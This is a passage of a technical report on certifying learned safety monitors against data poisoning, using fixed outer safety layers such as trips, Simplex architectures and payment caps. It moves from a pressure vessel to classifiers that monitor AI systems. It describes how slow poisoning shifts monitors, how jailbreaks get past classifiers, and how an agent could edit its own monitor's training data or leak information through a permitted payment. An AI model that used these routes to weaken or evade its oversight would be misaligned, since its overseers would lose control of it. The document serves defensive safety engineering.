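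On image data, the guarantees vary widely with the difficulty of the task. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted samples for handwritten digits, but against only nine for small colour photographs.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) describes partition voting as still the leading certified defence against general poisoning. The original method assumes that a single bad sample can change a model's vote, whereas the paper's method calculates how many wrong labels each model can withstand. On the same colour photographs, an ensemble of ten models under the new calculation tolerated up to 26.5 per cent more wrong labels in the median than an ensemble of 1,000 under the original one. This greatly reduces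 the computation needed, but the guarantee covers only changed labels. It does not cover the vessel's adversary, who changes the readings, and a monitor that learns from normal operation has no labels to change.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extend partition voting to language models. They certify an AI agent's choice of software tools when an adversary may modify up to 0.5 per cent of the training data. In tests of practical backdoor attacks, the defence reduced the success rate from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent. Running an ensemble for every answer is slow, and they leave speeding it up as an open problem. For comparison, 0.5 per cent of the vessel's four-week training set is about 200 readings, or less than three and a half hours of data.

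*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) is the work closest to the vessel's monitor. It considers an adversary who watches a model learn and adapts each poisoned point to the model's current state. One example estimates an average with the same update as the vessel's monitor, except that the defender may add random noise. The method bounds the adversary's long-run effect and uses that bound to choose how much noise to add. But it assumes that each point has a fixed probability of being hostile, so it does not cover a long run of consecutive false readings. It also requires hostile points to stay within a fixed set. The paper applies the method to averages and linear classifiers and leaves deep learning to future work.

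Most of these guarantees are conservative, meaning that a model may withstand more poisoning than can be proved. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) calculate the exact worst case by combining poisoning, training and testing in one optimisation problem. For a linear model with 100 training points, they could prove the worst case within an hour only for up to five wrong labels. An exact result for a neural network trained on tens of thousands of readings is therefore a long way off.

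Better proofs may not raise the budgets by much either. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poison any learning method can withstand. If the conjecture is correct, partition voting with the most data-efficient models already comes within a constant factor of that limit.

### Gates between the data and the running monitor

No certified budget covers a sensor that somebody falsifies for weeks, so a plant also needs checks before new data or a new model can affect the running monitor. In the later theorem by Kloft and Laskov, the detector stops learning and returns to a safe earlier state if its false alarm rate on clean data exceeds a limit q. The expected shift is then at most

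r × (ν + q(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − q)).

The vessel's ceiling is 0.23 bar with ν = 0.1 and q = 0.005, the limit they chose for their web traffic. This is only slightly above the 0.22 bar calculated earlier. This theorem no longer assumes that the detector accepts every clean point, but it requires the clean points to be distributed symmetrically.

The formula gives no upper limit at ν = 1, but the test still works if the clean readings come from a trusted hold-out set, which the plant stores separately and never uses for training. Suppose this set contains 500 readings spread evenly between 19 and 21 bar. When the centre reaches 21.1 bar, the monitor rejects about 25 of them, ten times the permitted rate. The test therefore stops the shift at little more than 1 bar, even if the adversary controls every new reading.

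The hold-out set must be out of the adversary's reach. If the plant measures false alarms on live readings instead, an adversary who controls the transmitter also controls the test. A neural network must also be tested on a second set, made up of dangerous signals that should raise an alarm, because a poisoned network can still pass the false-alarm test. Genuine drift makes the stored readings outdated, so a monitor correctly retrained after a change of product to 23 bar would fail the test just as a poisoned one would. Somebody then has to collect and check a new set.

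Provenance checks establish where each reading came from and who has handled it since. For example, if the transmitter signs its readings, the plant can detect a value that somebody later changed in the historian. The adversary must not have access to the signing keys or the transmitter, because the transmitter will also sign false measurements. The check also accepts genuine readings from a vessel that an operator has deliberately run too high, so a reviewer still needs to compare the readings with a production schedule that the operator cannot edit.

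Delayed adoption keeps new readings out of training until somebody has had time to find a problem. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing data for perhaps 24 hours, mainly to get a reliable estimate of the false alarm rate. A plant would need a longer delay against slow poisoning. If somebody has a 10 per cent chance of noticing an attack each week, an eight-week attack goes unnoticed with a probability of 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. Waiting another four weeks reduces this to 0.9¹², or 28 per cent, provided that the evidence remains visible. However, the monitor then follows genuine drift a month late. The delay does not help if the only evidence is in the readings that the adversary controls, so the person checking needs another source.

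Rollback restores an earlier version of the monitor, but the most recent earlier version may already be poisoned. If poisoning has raised the centre by 0.5 bar a week for six weeks, going back one week only lowers it from 23 to 22.5 bar. The plant should keep at least one version that engineers have checked against an outside reference, in storage that the retraining script cannot overwrite. The plant also has to remove the suspect readings from the archive, because otherwise the next retraining will poison the restored monitor again.

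## What a frozen or separately verified layer can bound

A plant can also assume that a poisoned model will eventually get past its gates, and put safeguards around the model to limit the damage. Christian Agrell, director of the AI research programme at the Norwegian risk company DNV, argues for this in Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026) ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failures"). His examples include independent monitoring and fixed limits that the AI cannot exceed.

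### A learned component inside a fixed boundary

In runtime assurance, a simple, trusted mechanism watches a controller that nobody can fully verify and overrides it when necessary. The controller may be a person or a neural network, because the mechanism does not depend on how the controller works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, introduce the idea with a case from May 2016, when a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, levelled the wings and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

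The Simplex architecture is a common form of runtime assurance. A high-performance controller normally runs the system, while a monitor repeatedly checks the system's state. If that state comes too close to danger, the monitor switches control to a simple backup that engineers have verified. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller. A secondary controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup need not match the functions of the learned controller. On the vessel, closing the feed valve is enough, even though it stops production.

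The switch has to happen early enough for the backup to work. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not yet hit anything, but no braking can save it. The vessel has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the pressure rises by v bar a minute and the trip takes t minutes to detect this and close the valve, the pressure peaks at

p = L + vt,

where L is the trip limit. With L = 28, v = 2 and t = 0.5, the peak is 29 bar, just below the relief valve's setting of 30. If a faster reaction raises v to 6, the calculated peak is 31 bar, so the relief valve has to open even though the trip worked as designed.

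### ASTM F3269 and the architecture in TR 5469

Aviation has a standard for this arrangement, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269. The standards body ASTM wrote it mainly for drones. It places four trusted components around an untrusted "complex function", which may be a learned one:

- An input manager checks incoming data for errors and inconsistencies.
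- A safety monitor compares the function's output, or the aircraft's behaviour, with a threshold.
- A recovery function produces a safe output.
- A switch passes on either the complex function's output or the recovery function's.

The designers derive the threshold from bounds that the aircraft must never cross, and crossing them counts as a failure of the whole arrangement. The threshold may vary with conditions, but they must determine it during design. A threshold that is automatically recalculated every week from operating data would be unlikely to qualify.

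The 2021 edition allows upgrades to the complex function after certification. Hobbs and colleagues likewise say that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when the primary controller changes. This is the main benefit for a retrained monitor, because without an outer layer each new model may need the full modification procedure of clause 17.

TR 5469 describes a related architecture, which Myklebust and colleagues adapt to a safety instrumented function. The trained model sits between the sensors and the final elements, and its output passes through voting and limiting logic. A supervisory component compares the output with a safe domain. It can restrict the output or switch to a backup, which is either a person or a program without AI and does little more than bring the plant to a safe state. The supervisor may itself be an AI system. If it is also retrained on data from the plant's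 historian, the same poisoned data could shift both the model and the supervisor's limits.

On the vessel, the limiting logic could be a single line. If the learned component proposes to close the valve above c + 2 bar, where c is its centre, the program uses

L = max(24, min(28, c + 2)).

The valve closes at a pressure between 24 and 28 bar, however far poisoning moves the centre. Unlike an anchor, which limits what the model can learn, this rule limits only the model's output.

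As with the frozen copy, the plant should not require both the model and the fixed limit to signal a trip before the valve closes, because a poisoned model could then block the trip.

### Giving the checker the full SIL

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* applies the same idea to certification. If a task requires SIL 2, engineers build the checker to SIL 2 and treat the learned component as not safety-related. They must first show that the two are sufficiently independent by analysing common causes of failure and failures that spread from one to the other, then removing the underlying causes. Without this separation, according to the paper, engineers have to revalidate the whole learned system after any retraining.

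This fits IEC 61511 quite well, because clause 11.2.2 leaves software outside the SIS if the software cannot harm a safety function. But the operating company then cannot count the learned component towards the SIL. If it wants to claim a risk reduction factor of 10 for that component as a separate layer, it has to justify the factor independently, and poisoned training data can eliminate that risk reduction.

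The plant also has to keep the checker outside the boundary of the untrusted function it watches. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) requires the checker to have trusted inputs and a higher level of assurance than that function. If the checker sits inside the boundary, either it loses its higher assurance or engineers have to raise the whole function to the same level. A 28-bar trip would have this problem if it received its pressure value from the learned monitor's filtering software.

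Marszal's objection that AI is not needed in a safety function applies here too, because the checker meets the whole SIL by itself. But the learned monitor can warn before the trip and prevent some shutdowns. Hobbs and colleagues write that runtime assurance should increase confidence in safety, and that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

### Implementations from 2025 and 2026

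Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a small rover that drives down a corridor under the control of a neural network. Its computer runs two isolated virtual machines. The first runs the network and has internet access. The second has no internet access, reads a laser distance sensor, runs the safety checks and drives the motors. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the second machine limits the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1. If the rover gets closer still, the machine stops it until a person acknowledges the stop.

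When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, it reacted within 100 milliseconds, one cycle of the sensor. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's output, the checker reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover completed the course. Nesti and colleagues concede that this may not count as a proper cyber attack, and nobody poisoned the training data. But a check on speed and distance works the same way whatever caused the network to output too high a speed. The sensor is the weaker point, because the network and the checker get their distances from the same laser and a false distance would cause errors in both.

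*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test on a modified F-16. The software gradually blends a safe manoeuvre into the pilot's commands as the aircraft approaches a limit. In five flights in September 2024, it passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. For example, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The load did exceed its 4 g limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft responded to commands with a slight delay. An engineer should therefore set the limit with some margin.

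These flights are useful evidence about hostile inputs, although the software supervised a person, not an AI. But 14 successes without a failure is a small sample. By the formula used earlier for test demands, it shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure probability is below about 0.19. Confidence in such a system has to come mostly from the mathematical proof behind it, which is valid only if the model of the aircraft is accurate.

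Computing time does not seem to be an obstacle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a Simplex system on a mobile robot that took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide which controller to use, and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The system remained safe when the researchers injected faults. The harder problem is calculating the region from which the backup can recover. If engineers underestimate this region, the checker takes over from the learned controller more often than necessary.

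Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes an implementation of the TR 5469 architecture for Hitachi. A simulated robot arm moved a workpiece while a person entered its workspace. In 10,000 scenarios, each protective measure raised the share that ended safely, and all of them together raised it further. But the protection sometimes intervened when the learned controller would have finished safely on its own. Fraunhofer IKS considered the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

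### The most that poisoning can cost

The vessel's numbers show what a fixed outer layer achieves. With 0.1 demands a year, a PFD of 0.1 for the monitor and the operator's response together, and a PFD of 0.005 for the SIS, the earlier calculation gave 5 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year. If poisoning disables the monitor completely, its PFD becomes 1:

0.1 × 1 × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year.

At worst, poisoning raises the monitor's probability of failure on demand (PFD) from 0.1 to 1, the maximum for any probability. Accidents then become ten times as frequent, one every 2,000 years instead of one every 20,000. This factor of ten is the monitor's risk reduction credit. If the original PFD is M, poisoning can increase accident frequency by at most a factor of 1/M, however skilled the attacker.

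The cap of 5 × 10⁻⁴ requires fewer assumptions than the original estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is correct only if the monitor and the SIS fail independently. The cap holds even if they do not, because an accident requires a demand on which the SIS fails, whatever the monitor does. It also holds whether the attacker poisons the monitor all year or only at the worst moments. Tantawy and colleagues show that multiplying the number of demands by the probability that the layers fail gives the expected number of accidents without assuming a particular distribution of demands.

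A plant can avoid even the tenfold loss by giving the monitor no credit, but it then needs a better SIS to reach the same target:

| Credit for the monitor | PFD of the SIS | Calculated accidents per year | After total loss of the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| None | 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| None | 0.0005 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the last row, the SIS has moved from the SIL 2 range to SIL 3. If the shutdown valve accounts for nearly all of the PFD, adding a second valve in series would be enough. With a failure rate of 0.01 a year for each valve, yearly tests and a β of 5 per cent, the earlier formula gives the pair a PFD of about 0.0003. The plant needs this upgrade to be protected against a total loss of the monitor. A working monitor would reduce accidents further, to about 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, but the plant would not have to rely on it.

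An analysis that gives the monitor no credit can still depend on it through the demand rate. This happens when the analyst leaves the monitor out of the calculation but takes the demand rate from records of how often the trip has acted. If the monitor and the operators have been stopping nine excursions in ten, the recorded rate is 0.01 demands a year instead of 0.1. The calculation then gives 0.01 × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, the same result as with a credit of 10, and poisoning would raise the true frequency tenfold. The analyst should instead estimate how often excursions would reach 28 bar if nobody responded to the monitor.

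### Attackers who create demands

The cap assumes that the attacker cannot add demands. If somebody causes a further a demands a year while the monitor is disabled, the limit becomes

(0.1 + a) × 0.005.

With a = 0.01, this is 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, only slightly above the cap. An attacker who knows the test schedule can do a little better by striking just before a test. With yearly tests, the average PFD of 0.005 corresponds to a failure rate of 0.01 a year, so the PFD reaches about 0.01 at the end of the interval. The total is then 6 × 10⁻⁴.

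An operator with authority over the set point could create demands much more often, for example once a month. The multiplication no longer works then, because each demand also tests the trip. Any dangerous fault in the SIS would meet a demand within about a month, so the accident frequency approaches the failure rate of 0.01 a year, which is 200 times the original estimate. The plant should notice long before an accident, since a trip that acts every month is a clear sign of trouble. It can also limit the set point to a fixed range that the operator cannot change.

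Unlike a monitor that only raises alarms, a learned controller can push the pressure up by itself, so the cap does not carry over directly to the Simplex systems described above. Poisoning their learned controllers could create demands continually, just as the doubled speed repeatedly drove the rover into its safety zones. For the checker in such a system, a failure rate per hour is a better measure than a PFD, because the checker may have to act at any time.

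### Sensors and access to the outer layer

The cap also holds only if the SIS keeps its PFD of 0.005 during an attack. The SIS will not keep it if the trip reads a transmitter that the attacker has falsified, or if the attacker can rewrite the trip's program, as in the Triton attack. In the earlier calculation, a falsified transmitter led to about one accident a century.

The trip therefore needs its own pressure sensor, preferably on its own connection to the vessel, with wiring that does not pass through the BPCS. A consistency check like the one in ASTM's input manager can also help, for example by comparing a boiling liquid's pressure with its temperature, if the temperature sensor is also out of the attacker's reach.

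### What the trip leaves uncovered

A trip at 28 bar does nothing below 28 bar, so a poisoned monitor can let the pressure rise from 22 to 28 bar without warning. At 0.5 bar a minute, the operators lose 12 minutes in which they might have found the cause and avoided a shutdown. A fixed alarm at 25 bar, on equipment that the retraining script cannot change, can give them back half of this time. The alarm would still be 2 bar above the operating pressure when the vessel runs the product that needs 23 bar.

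Harm below the trip limit, such as spoiled product or faster wear, also remains. These losses may fall outside the standard's scope, but they will matter to the plant's owner.

Hazards that no fixed limit describes are more serious, because the learned monitor may be the only layer that detects them. If there are 0.1 such events a year and the monitor and operator miss one in ten, the accident frequency is 0.01 a year. Total loss of the monitor raises it to 0.1. The increase is still tenfold, but a cap of one accident every ten years offers little reassurance. The cap is useful only if the risk without the monitor is tolerable.

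The same gap exists in autonomous driving. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that existing safety filters mostly check whether a command would cause a collision, take the vehicle off the drivable area or require an infeasible manoeuvre. A command can pass all of these checks and still send the vehicle on a route that enters a restricted area or that it lacks the budget to finish. Engineers at a plant can reduce the gap by adding limits on other quantities, but they first have to recognise the hazard and find something measurable that indicates it.

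### False trips

Poisoning can also make a monitor too sensitive. If the learned component can close the valve whenever it detects something abnormal, an adversary can train it to treat normal pressures as dangerous. A checker that looks only for unsafe commands will let these closures through, because closing the valve counts as safe.

Shutdowns carry risk because temperatures and pressures change quickly, operators do by hand what the control system normally does, and the plant then has to start up again. Suppose each shutdown and restart has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident as serious as a rupture. The working monitor prevents 5 × 10⁻⁴ − 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, so an average of 4.5 false trips a year would cancel its benefit. The 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption, which a plant can replace with its own estimate.

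In the rule for L above, the lower limit of 24 bar prevents the most obvious abuse. Even if poisoning moves the centre down to 15 bar, the valve stays open at the normal 20 bar. The plant could also restrict the learned component to raising alarms and let only the fixed trip close the valve. Operators might still shut the plant down in response to a convincing false alarm, so they need an independent pressure display to check alarms against.

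Tighter fixed limits would trigger more often when nothing is wrong. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side zones small because the corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. Similarly, a trip at 24 bar would leave the vessel only 1 bar of margin at a product pressure of 23 bar.

### Fixed limits that become wrong

An adversary cannot move a fixed limit through training data, but the process around it may change. In the earlier example, a faster reaction can make a limit of 28 bar too high. Corrosion can do the same by reducing the pressure that the vessel can withstand. More generally, Hobbs and colleagues point out that a guarantee derived from a model becomes invalid when the real system departs significantly from that model.

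Pressure readings do not show how much pressure a vessel can withstand. If the wall has become thinner, a reading of 20 bar looks the same as before. The strongest argument for learning is that a retrained monitor might follow such changes, but engineers still need an inspection, a new calculation and a modification under clause 17.

If the changes are known in advance, the plant can keep several approved limits. It might use 28 bar for one product and 26 bar for another with a faster reaction, and select the limit from a production schedule that the retraining script cannot write to. This adds the risk that somebody selects the wrong product. A plant unsure of its selection procedure could use the lower limit for both products and accept more trips.

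### Four kinds of outer layer

Relief valves, hard-wired trips, verified programs and frozen learned models can all withstand poisoning that begins after their installation. They differ in what else an engineer can rely on:

| Outer layer | What it guarantees if its parts work | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Opens at a set pressure without power, software or data | Plugging, too small a size, a hazard other than pressure |
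| Hard-wired trip | Closes the valve at a set pressure, with no program to alter | A false signal, a hidden relay fault, a wrong setting made on site |
| Verified program | Carries out its specification for the inputs that the proof covers | A wrong specification, false inputs, unauthorised changes |
| Frozen learned model | Responds to the same input as it did when the plant froze it | Earlier poisoning, gaps in its training, evasion, drift |

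The relief valve is the hardest layer for a remote attacker to reach, but it also provides the least protection. It releases the vessel's contents instead of stopping the feed. Engineers size it for a particular flow, so a reaction much faster than they planned for could overwhelm it.

A hard-wired trip stops the feed before anything escapes. It suits a simple limit, such as a pressure of 28 bar, but is awkward when the dangerous condition depends on several measurements.

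A verified program can handle such conditions, for instance by measuring the rate of rise and closing the valve as soon as p + vt reaches 29 bar. At 2 bar a minute it would trip at 28 bar, and at 6 bar a minute at 26 bar, which solves the problem of the faster reaction. Verification shows that the program does this correctly, but not that 29 bar is the right value or that t is half a minute, so engineers have to test those separately.

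For the vessel, the best arrangement is probably a relief valve as the outermost layer, then a trip, then the learned monitor. The choice between a relay and a program for the trip depends mainly on whether one fixed pressure describes the hazard well enough.

### What freezing a learned model achieves

A frozen learned model differs from the other three because nobody wrote the rule it applies. Later readings cannot change a frozen model, so the 299 successful tests that support a PFD below 0.01 need to be run only once, not after every retraining.

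Freezing a model does not verify it. The vessel's simple monitor is easy to check, and once frozen it is a fixed alarm whose limit came from data. Freezing a neural network stops it from changing, but it is still complex and much harder to check. Hobbs and colleagues cite efforts to prove neural-network controllers safe, but say that the complexity and changing nature of these systems often prevent rigorous guarantees.

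Freezing the monitor also does not remove the effects of earlier poisoning. If the plant freezes the monitor after an attack has moved its centre to 23 bar, the alarm limit stays at 25 bar until somebody notices. In this respect freezing can be worse than rebuilding the monitor from recent readings, which would correct the error once those readings were clean again. The plant therefore has to establish where the training data came from before it freezes the model.

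A hidden weakness matters most when the frozen model is the outer layer. Suppose a network replaces the trip and has a PFD of 0.005 on representative tests, but contains a targeted poison of the kind described earlier. An attacker who triggers the poison 0.01 times a year, with the inner monitor also disabled, causes 0.01 accidents a year. The cap of 5 × 10⁻⁴ would then be too low by a factor of about twenty. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundant learned components can share faults, so a second frozen network might not help much.

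Evasion also remains possible, because a false signal misleads a frozen monitor as easily as a retrained one. Freezing a neural network may even make evasion easier. An attacker who obtains a copy can search for inputs that it misclassifies, and those inputs will work for as long as the plant uses that version.

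## Carrying the rules over to monitors of AI systems

Companies also use learned monitors to watch AI systems and the people who use them. These monitors include classifiers that block harmful requests and language models that review another model's proposed actions. IEC 61511 has no legal force here, so each of its rules is useful only as far as the reasoning behind it applies to such monitors.

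### How developers update their monitors

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by Anthropic, an AI company, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe, a very small classifier, reads the internal values that the guarded model computes as it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model trained as a classifier also examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of conversations to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 per cent.

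Most of the training examples for these classifiers are synthetic. Anthropic generates them from written rules about what the model may and may not help with. This protects the training set quite well, because users do not write the examples. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that data more representative of live traffic could produce better classifiers, and Anthropic already has a way to obtain such data. According to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, it may use consumer conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team. The policy does not specify which monitors learn from these conversations or how often. Huang and colleagues also report that Anthropic retrains classifiers on requests that got past them.

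Developers have good reasons to update their monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) finds that both probes and language-model classifiers still have difficulty with inputs that differ from their training data.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) proposes a more controlled way to update a monitor. The classifier stays unchanged, and small added probes estimate how likely each of its verdicts is to be wrong under the operator's written policy. If these estimates show a lasting shift, the operator labels fresh cases, refits the probes and tests them on cases not used in the fitting. The new probes go into service only if they catch nearly as much harmful content as before the shift and block hardly any more harmless content. In 79 of 100 simulated episodes, this procedure was enough within the labelling budget. In the others, the operator would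 have to retrain the classifier.

One step in this procedure resembles the vessel's moving filter. After a successful repair, the operator adds the new kind of traffic to the baseline, and the next alarm responds to changes from the updated baseline. Sandoval and Topcu assume no adversary, so their results do not show what happens if somebody increases the harmful traffic in small steps.

### Rules that carry over

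If training data are a write path to a monitor's parameters, a developer has to control write access to the data, including access by the AI system being monitored. An agent (an AI system that acts through software tools) might be able to edit the files that hold its monitor's training examples or the reviewers' labels, which would give it programming access to its own monitor. Ordinary file permissions can prevent this.

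Permissions cannot make a probe fully independent of the model it guards, because the probe reads that model's internal values. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that works with only one model for this reason. Each update of the guarded model changes the probe's input, even if nobody changes the probe. On the vessel, this would be like fitting a transmitter with a different scale, after which engineers would test the trip again. The paper also considers using the probe's scores to train the guarded model. A developer who did so could hardly claim that the two were independent.

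The same caution applies to counting layers. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two separate classifiers did. That is an advantage, but the pair still counts as one layer for credit purposes, because the classifier sees only the conversations that the probe passes on. If the probe fails to pass on 2 per cent of attacks, the system misses at least 2 per cent, however good the classifier is.

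Clause 17 of IEC 61511 requires a reason, an impact analysis, tests and an authorisation for each change, and none of these requirements is specific to chemical processes. The tests should count missed attacks separately from false alarms. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a study of retrained detectors for network intrusions, shows why. On one dataset, using 2,000 examples per class instead of 512 reduced false alarms from 31.2 to 27.5 per cent of harmless traffic, but detection of attacks fell from 97.86 to 97.51 per cent. The average of the two accuracies improved even though the detector missed about a sixth more attacks.

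A trial on live traffic is similarly limited because it measures how often the monitor flags something, but not how many attacks it misses. To measure misses, developers need test cases with known answers, preferably checked by somebody else. Anthropic, for example, ran several hundred synthetic prompts through a classifier of nuclear questions and shared the results with the National Nuclear Security Administration, a US government agency, which confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. By the earlier calculation, 299 tests without a miss support a miss rate below 1 per cent, but only for similar prompts and only until the next retraining.

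**Limits on credit.** Anthropic's first-generation classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86 to 4.4 per cent in the company's tests. That is a factor of about 20, which would be in the SIL 1 range. IEC 61511 would credit a control system not built to the standard with a factor of less than 10. The number 10 is a convention for process plants, and there is no particular reason it should suit a classifier. But the principle behind it carries over, so a developer should not give an agent much more dangerous permissions because its monitor did well in the developer's own tests.

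An operator can manually stop an agent by revoking its credentials at the service that carries out its actions, which is equivalent to pressing the vessel's independent emergency button. Telling the agent to stop is not equivalent, because that relies on the system that may have failed. The EU AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure for high-risk systems, but doesn't require it to be independent of the monitor.

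### Quantities that are hard to define

The numerical parts of the standard are much harder to transfer, starting with the PFD. In the final tests by Cunningham and colleagues, people hired to attack the system made about 198,000 attempts and discovered one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Dividing one by 198,000 gives 0.000005, which is what Cunningham and colleagues call a discovery rate, not a PFD. A PFD that low would be better than SIL 4 requires. But an attack had to succeed on at least six of eight target questions to count as serious, so the chance that the system fails against somebody who already knows the attack is closer to three in four.

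Even without an adversary, accuracy figures are a poor match for integrity levels. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, notes that developers typically aim for 80 to 99 per cent accuracy in AI models, whereas SIL 4 on a railway allows fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. A model that makes one decision a second with 99 per cent accuracy makes 36 errors an hour. Most of these errors may be harmless, but anyone relying on the model would need evidence of that.

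The demand rate for a classifier is also unknown. The vessel faces about 0.1 demands a year because control loops fail at a fairly steady rate. The number of attacks on a classifier depends on what attackers can gain, and it may jump when somebody publishes a method that works. The 0.05 per cent of conversations that Anthropic's system flagged is not a demand rate, because it includes harmless conversations and leaves out the attacks the system missed.

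A trip point is set on a measured quantity, and no instrument measures how harmful a text is. Sandoval and Topcu used a language model to judge whether conversations broke a written policy. The model agreed with human labels about 92 and 93 per cent of the time on their two datasets. Some of the disagreements may be errors in the human labels, but a technician would not calibrate a transmitter against an instrument that was wrong one time in thirteen. A classifier has a numerical threshold, but after retraining the same score can correspond to a different degree of harm.

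Finally, an AI system may have no obvious safe state. Refusing to answer often comes close, but refusing harmless questions has drawbacks. An agent interrupted while moving records between two databases could leave both incomplete. Its developers would have to design a safe state for each task, for example by keeping the old database until somebody has checked the new one.

### An agent that can issue payments

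Some AI systems have measurable limits and a clear safe state. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers' invoices. A learned monitor examines each payment before it goes out and holds back unusual ones for a person to review. Every week, the company retrains the monitor on the reviewed cases.

The bank enforces two fixed rules outside the monitor. It rejects any payment that would take the total for the last 24 hours above €10,000, and it pays only accounts on an allow-list. Neither the agent nor the retraining script has the credentials to change these rules. An employee can change them only with a colleague's approval.

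The monitor is open to slow poisoning of the kind described earlier. Suppose it holds back invoices that are more than 20 per cent above a supplier's usual amount, and retraining resets the usual amount to that of the latest approved invoices. A dishonest supplier who starts at €500 and charges 20 per cent more each week reaches

500 × 1.2¹⁷ ≈ €11,100

in the eighteenth week, after seventeen increases, provided that nobody objects to the earlier invoices. The cap rejects that payment. It would do so whatever the monitor had learned, because retraining does not affect the calculation.

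If D is the daily cap and a fraud continues for t days before somebody stops it, the total loss is at most D × t. The maximum loss therefore depends on how often the company checks its accounts as well as on the cap. With a daily cap of €10,000, a company that checks thoroughly every week can lose up to €70,000, and one that checks every 30 days can lose up to €300,000. A company that can tolerate a loss of €50,000 has to check at least every five days or lower the cap.

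A cap on each payment alone would not limit the daily loss, because the agent could send any number of payments. If the daily cap reset at midnight, €20,000 could leave within a few minutes. If ten agents each had their own cap, the company could lose €100,000 a day, so the cap should apply to the bank account rather than to each agent. The allow-list should contain account numbers, because an attacker can easily imitate a supplier's name.

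Most of the standard's rules fit this outer layer well. The trip point is a sum of money, and engineers can test the cap with a few payments just above and below it. In the safe state, the money stays in the account. A false trip delays an invoice, which is usually tolerable. A person can use a separate procedure to make a legitimate payment of €30,000.

But the two rules cover only part of what the agent can do:

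| What the agent does | Effect of the cap and the allow-list |
|---|---|
| Pays €50,000 to an unknown account | Both rules block it |
| Pays a dishonest listed supplier as much as possible | Loss of up to €10,000 a day |
| Pays €400 a day for goods that nobody ordered | None |
| Sends a supplier's confidential prices to a competitor | None |

The small payments use only 4 per cent of the daily cap, but over 250 working days they add up to €100,000. A monthly limit for each supplier would help. So would comparing invoices with delivery records, if the agent cannot write to those records.

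Harmful text is harder to guard against. The company can limit how many messages the agent sends and to whom, but a single message can do all the damage, and even the reference field of a permitted payment can carry confidential information. The learned monitor may be the only layer of protection against such text, so the company should assume that it will sometimes fail. The safest option is to give the agent no access to confidential prices.

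If people review only the payments that the monitor held back, its misses never reach the training set with a correct label. Reviewing a random sample of the payments it let through would correct this, and would also give the company a chance to notice a slow rise in invoices.

### The dispute over integrity levels and safety cases

Safety engineers have proposed bringing more of this discipline to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) suggest industry standards equivalent to SILs for particular hazards, and see a possible counterpart in the levels that developers already use, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. However, a SIL grades how reliably a protective function must work, while the developers' levels mainly grade how dangerous a model's capabilities are. A developer could therefore place a model at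 the right level and still not know how reliable the model's monitor has to be.

The main argument for borrowing from functional safety is that frontier AI has no standard specifying how much safety work a given risk requires, while cars and aircraft do. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out this gap, which leaves developers to decide for themselves how much is enough. A developer under commercial pressure has an incentive to decide that it has done enough.

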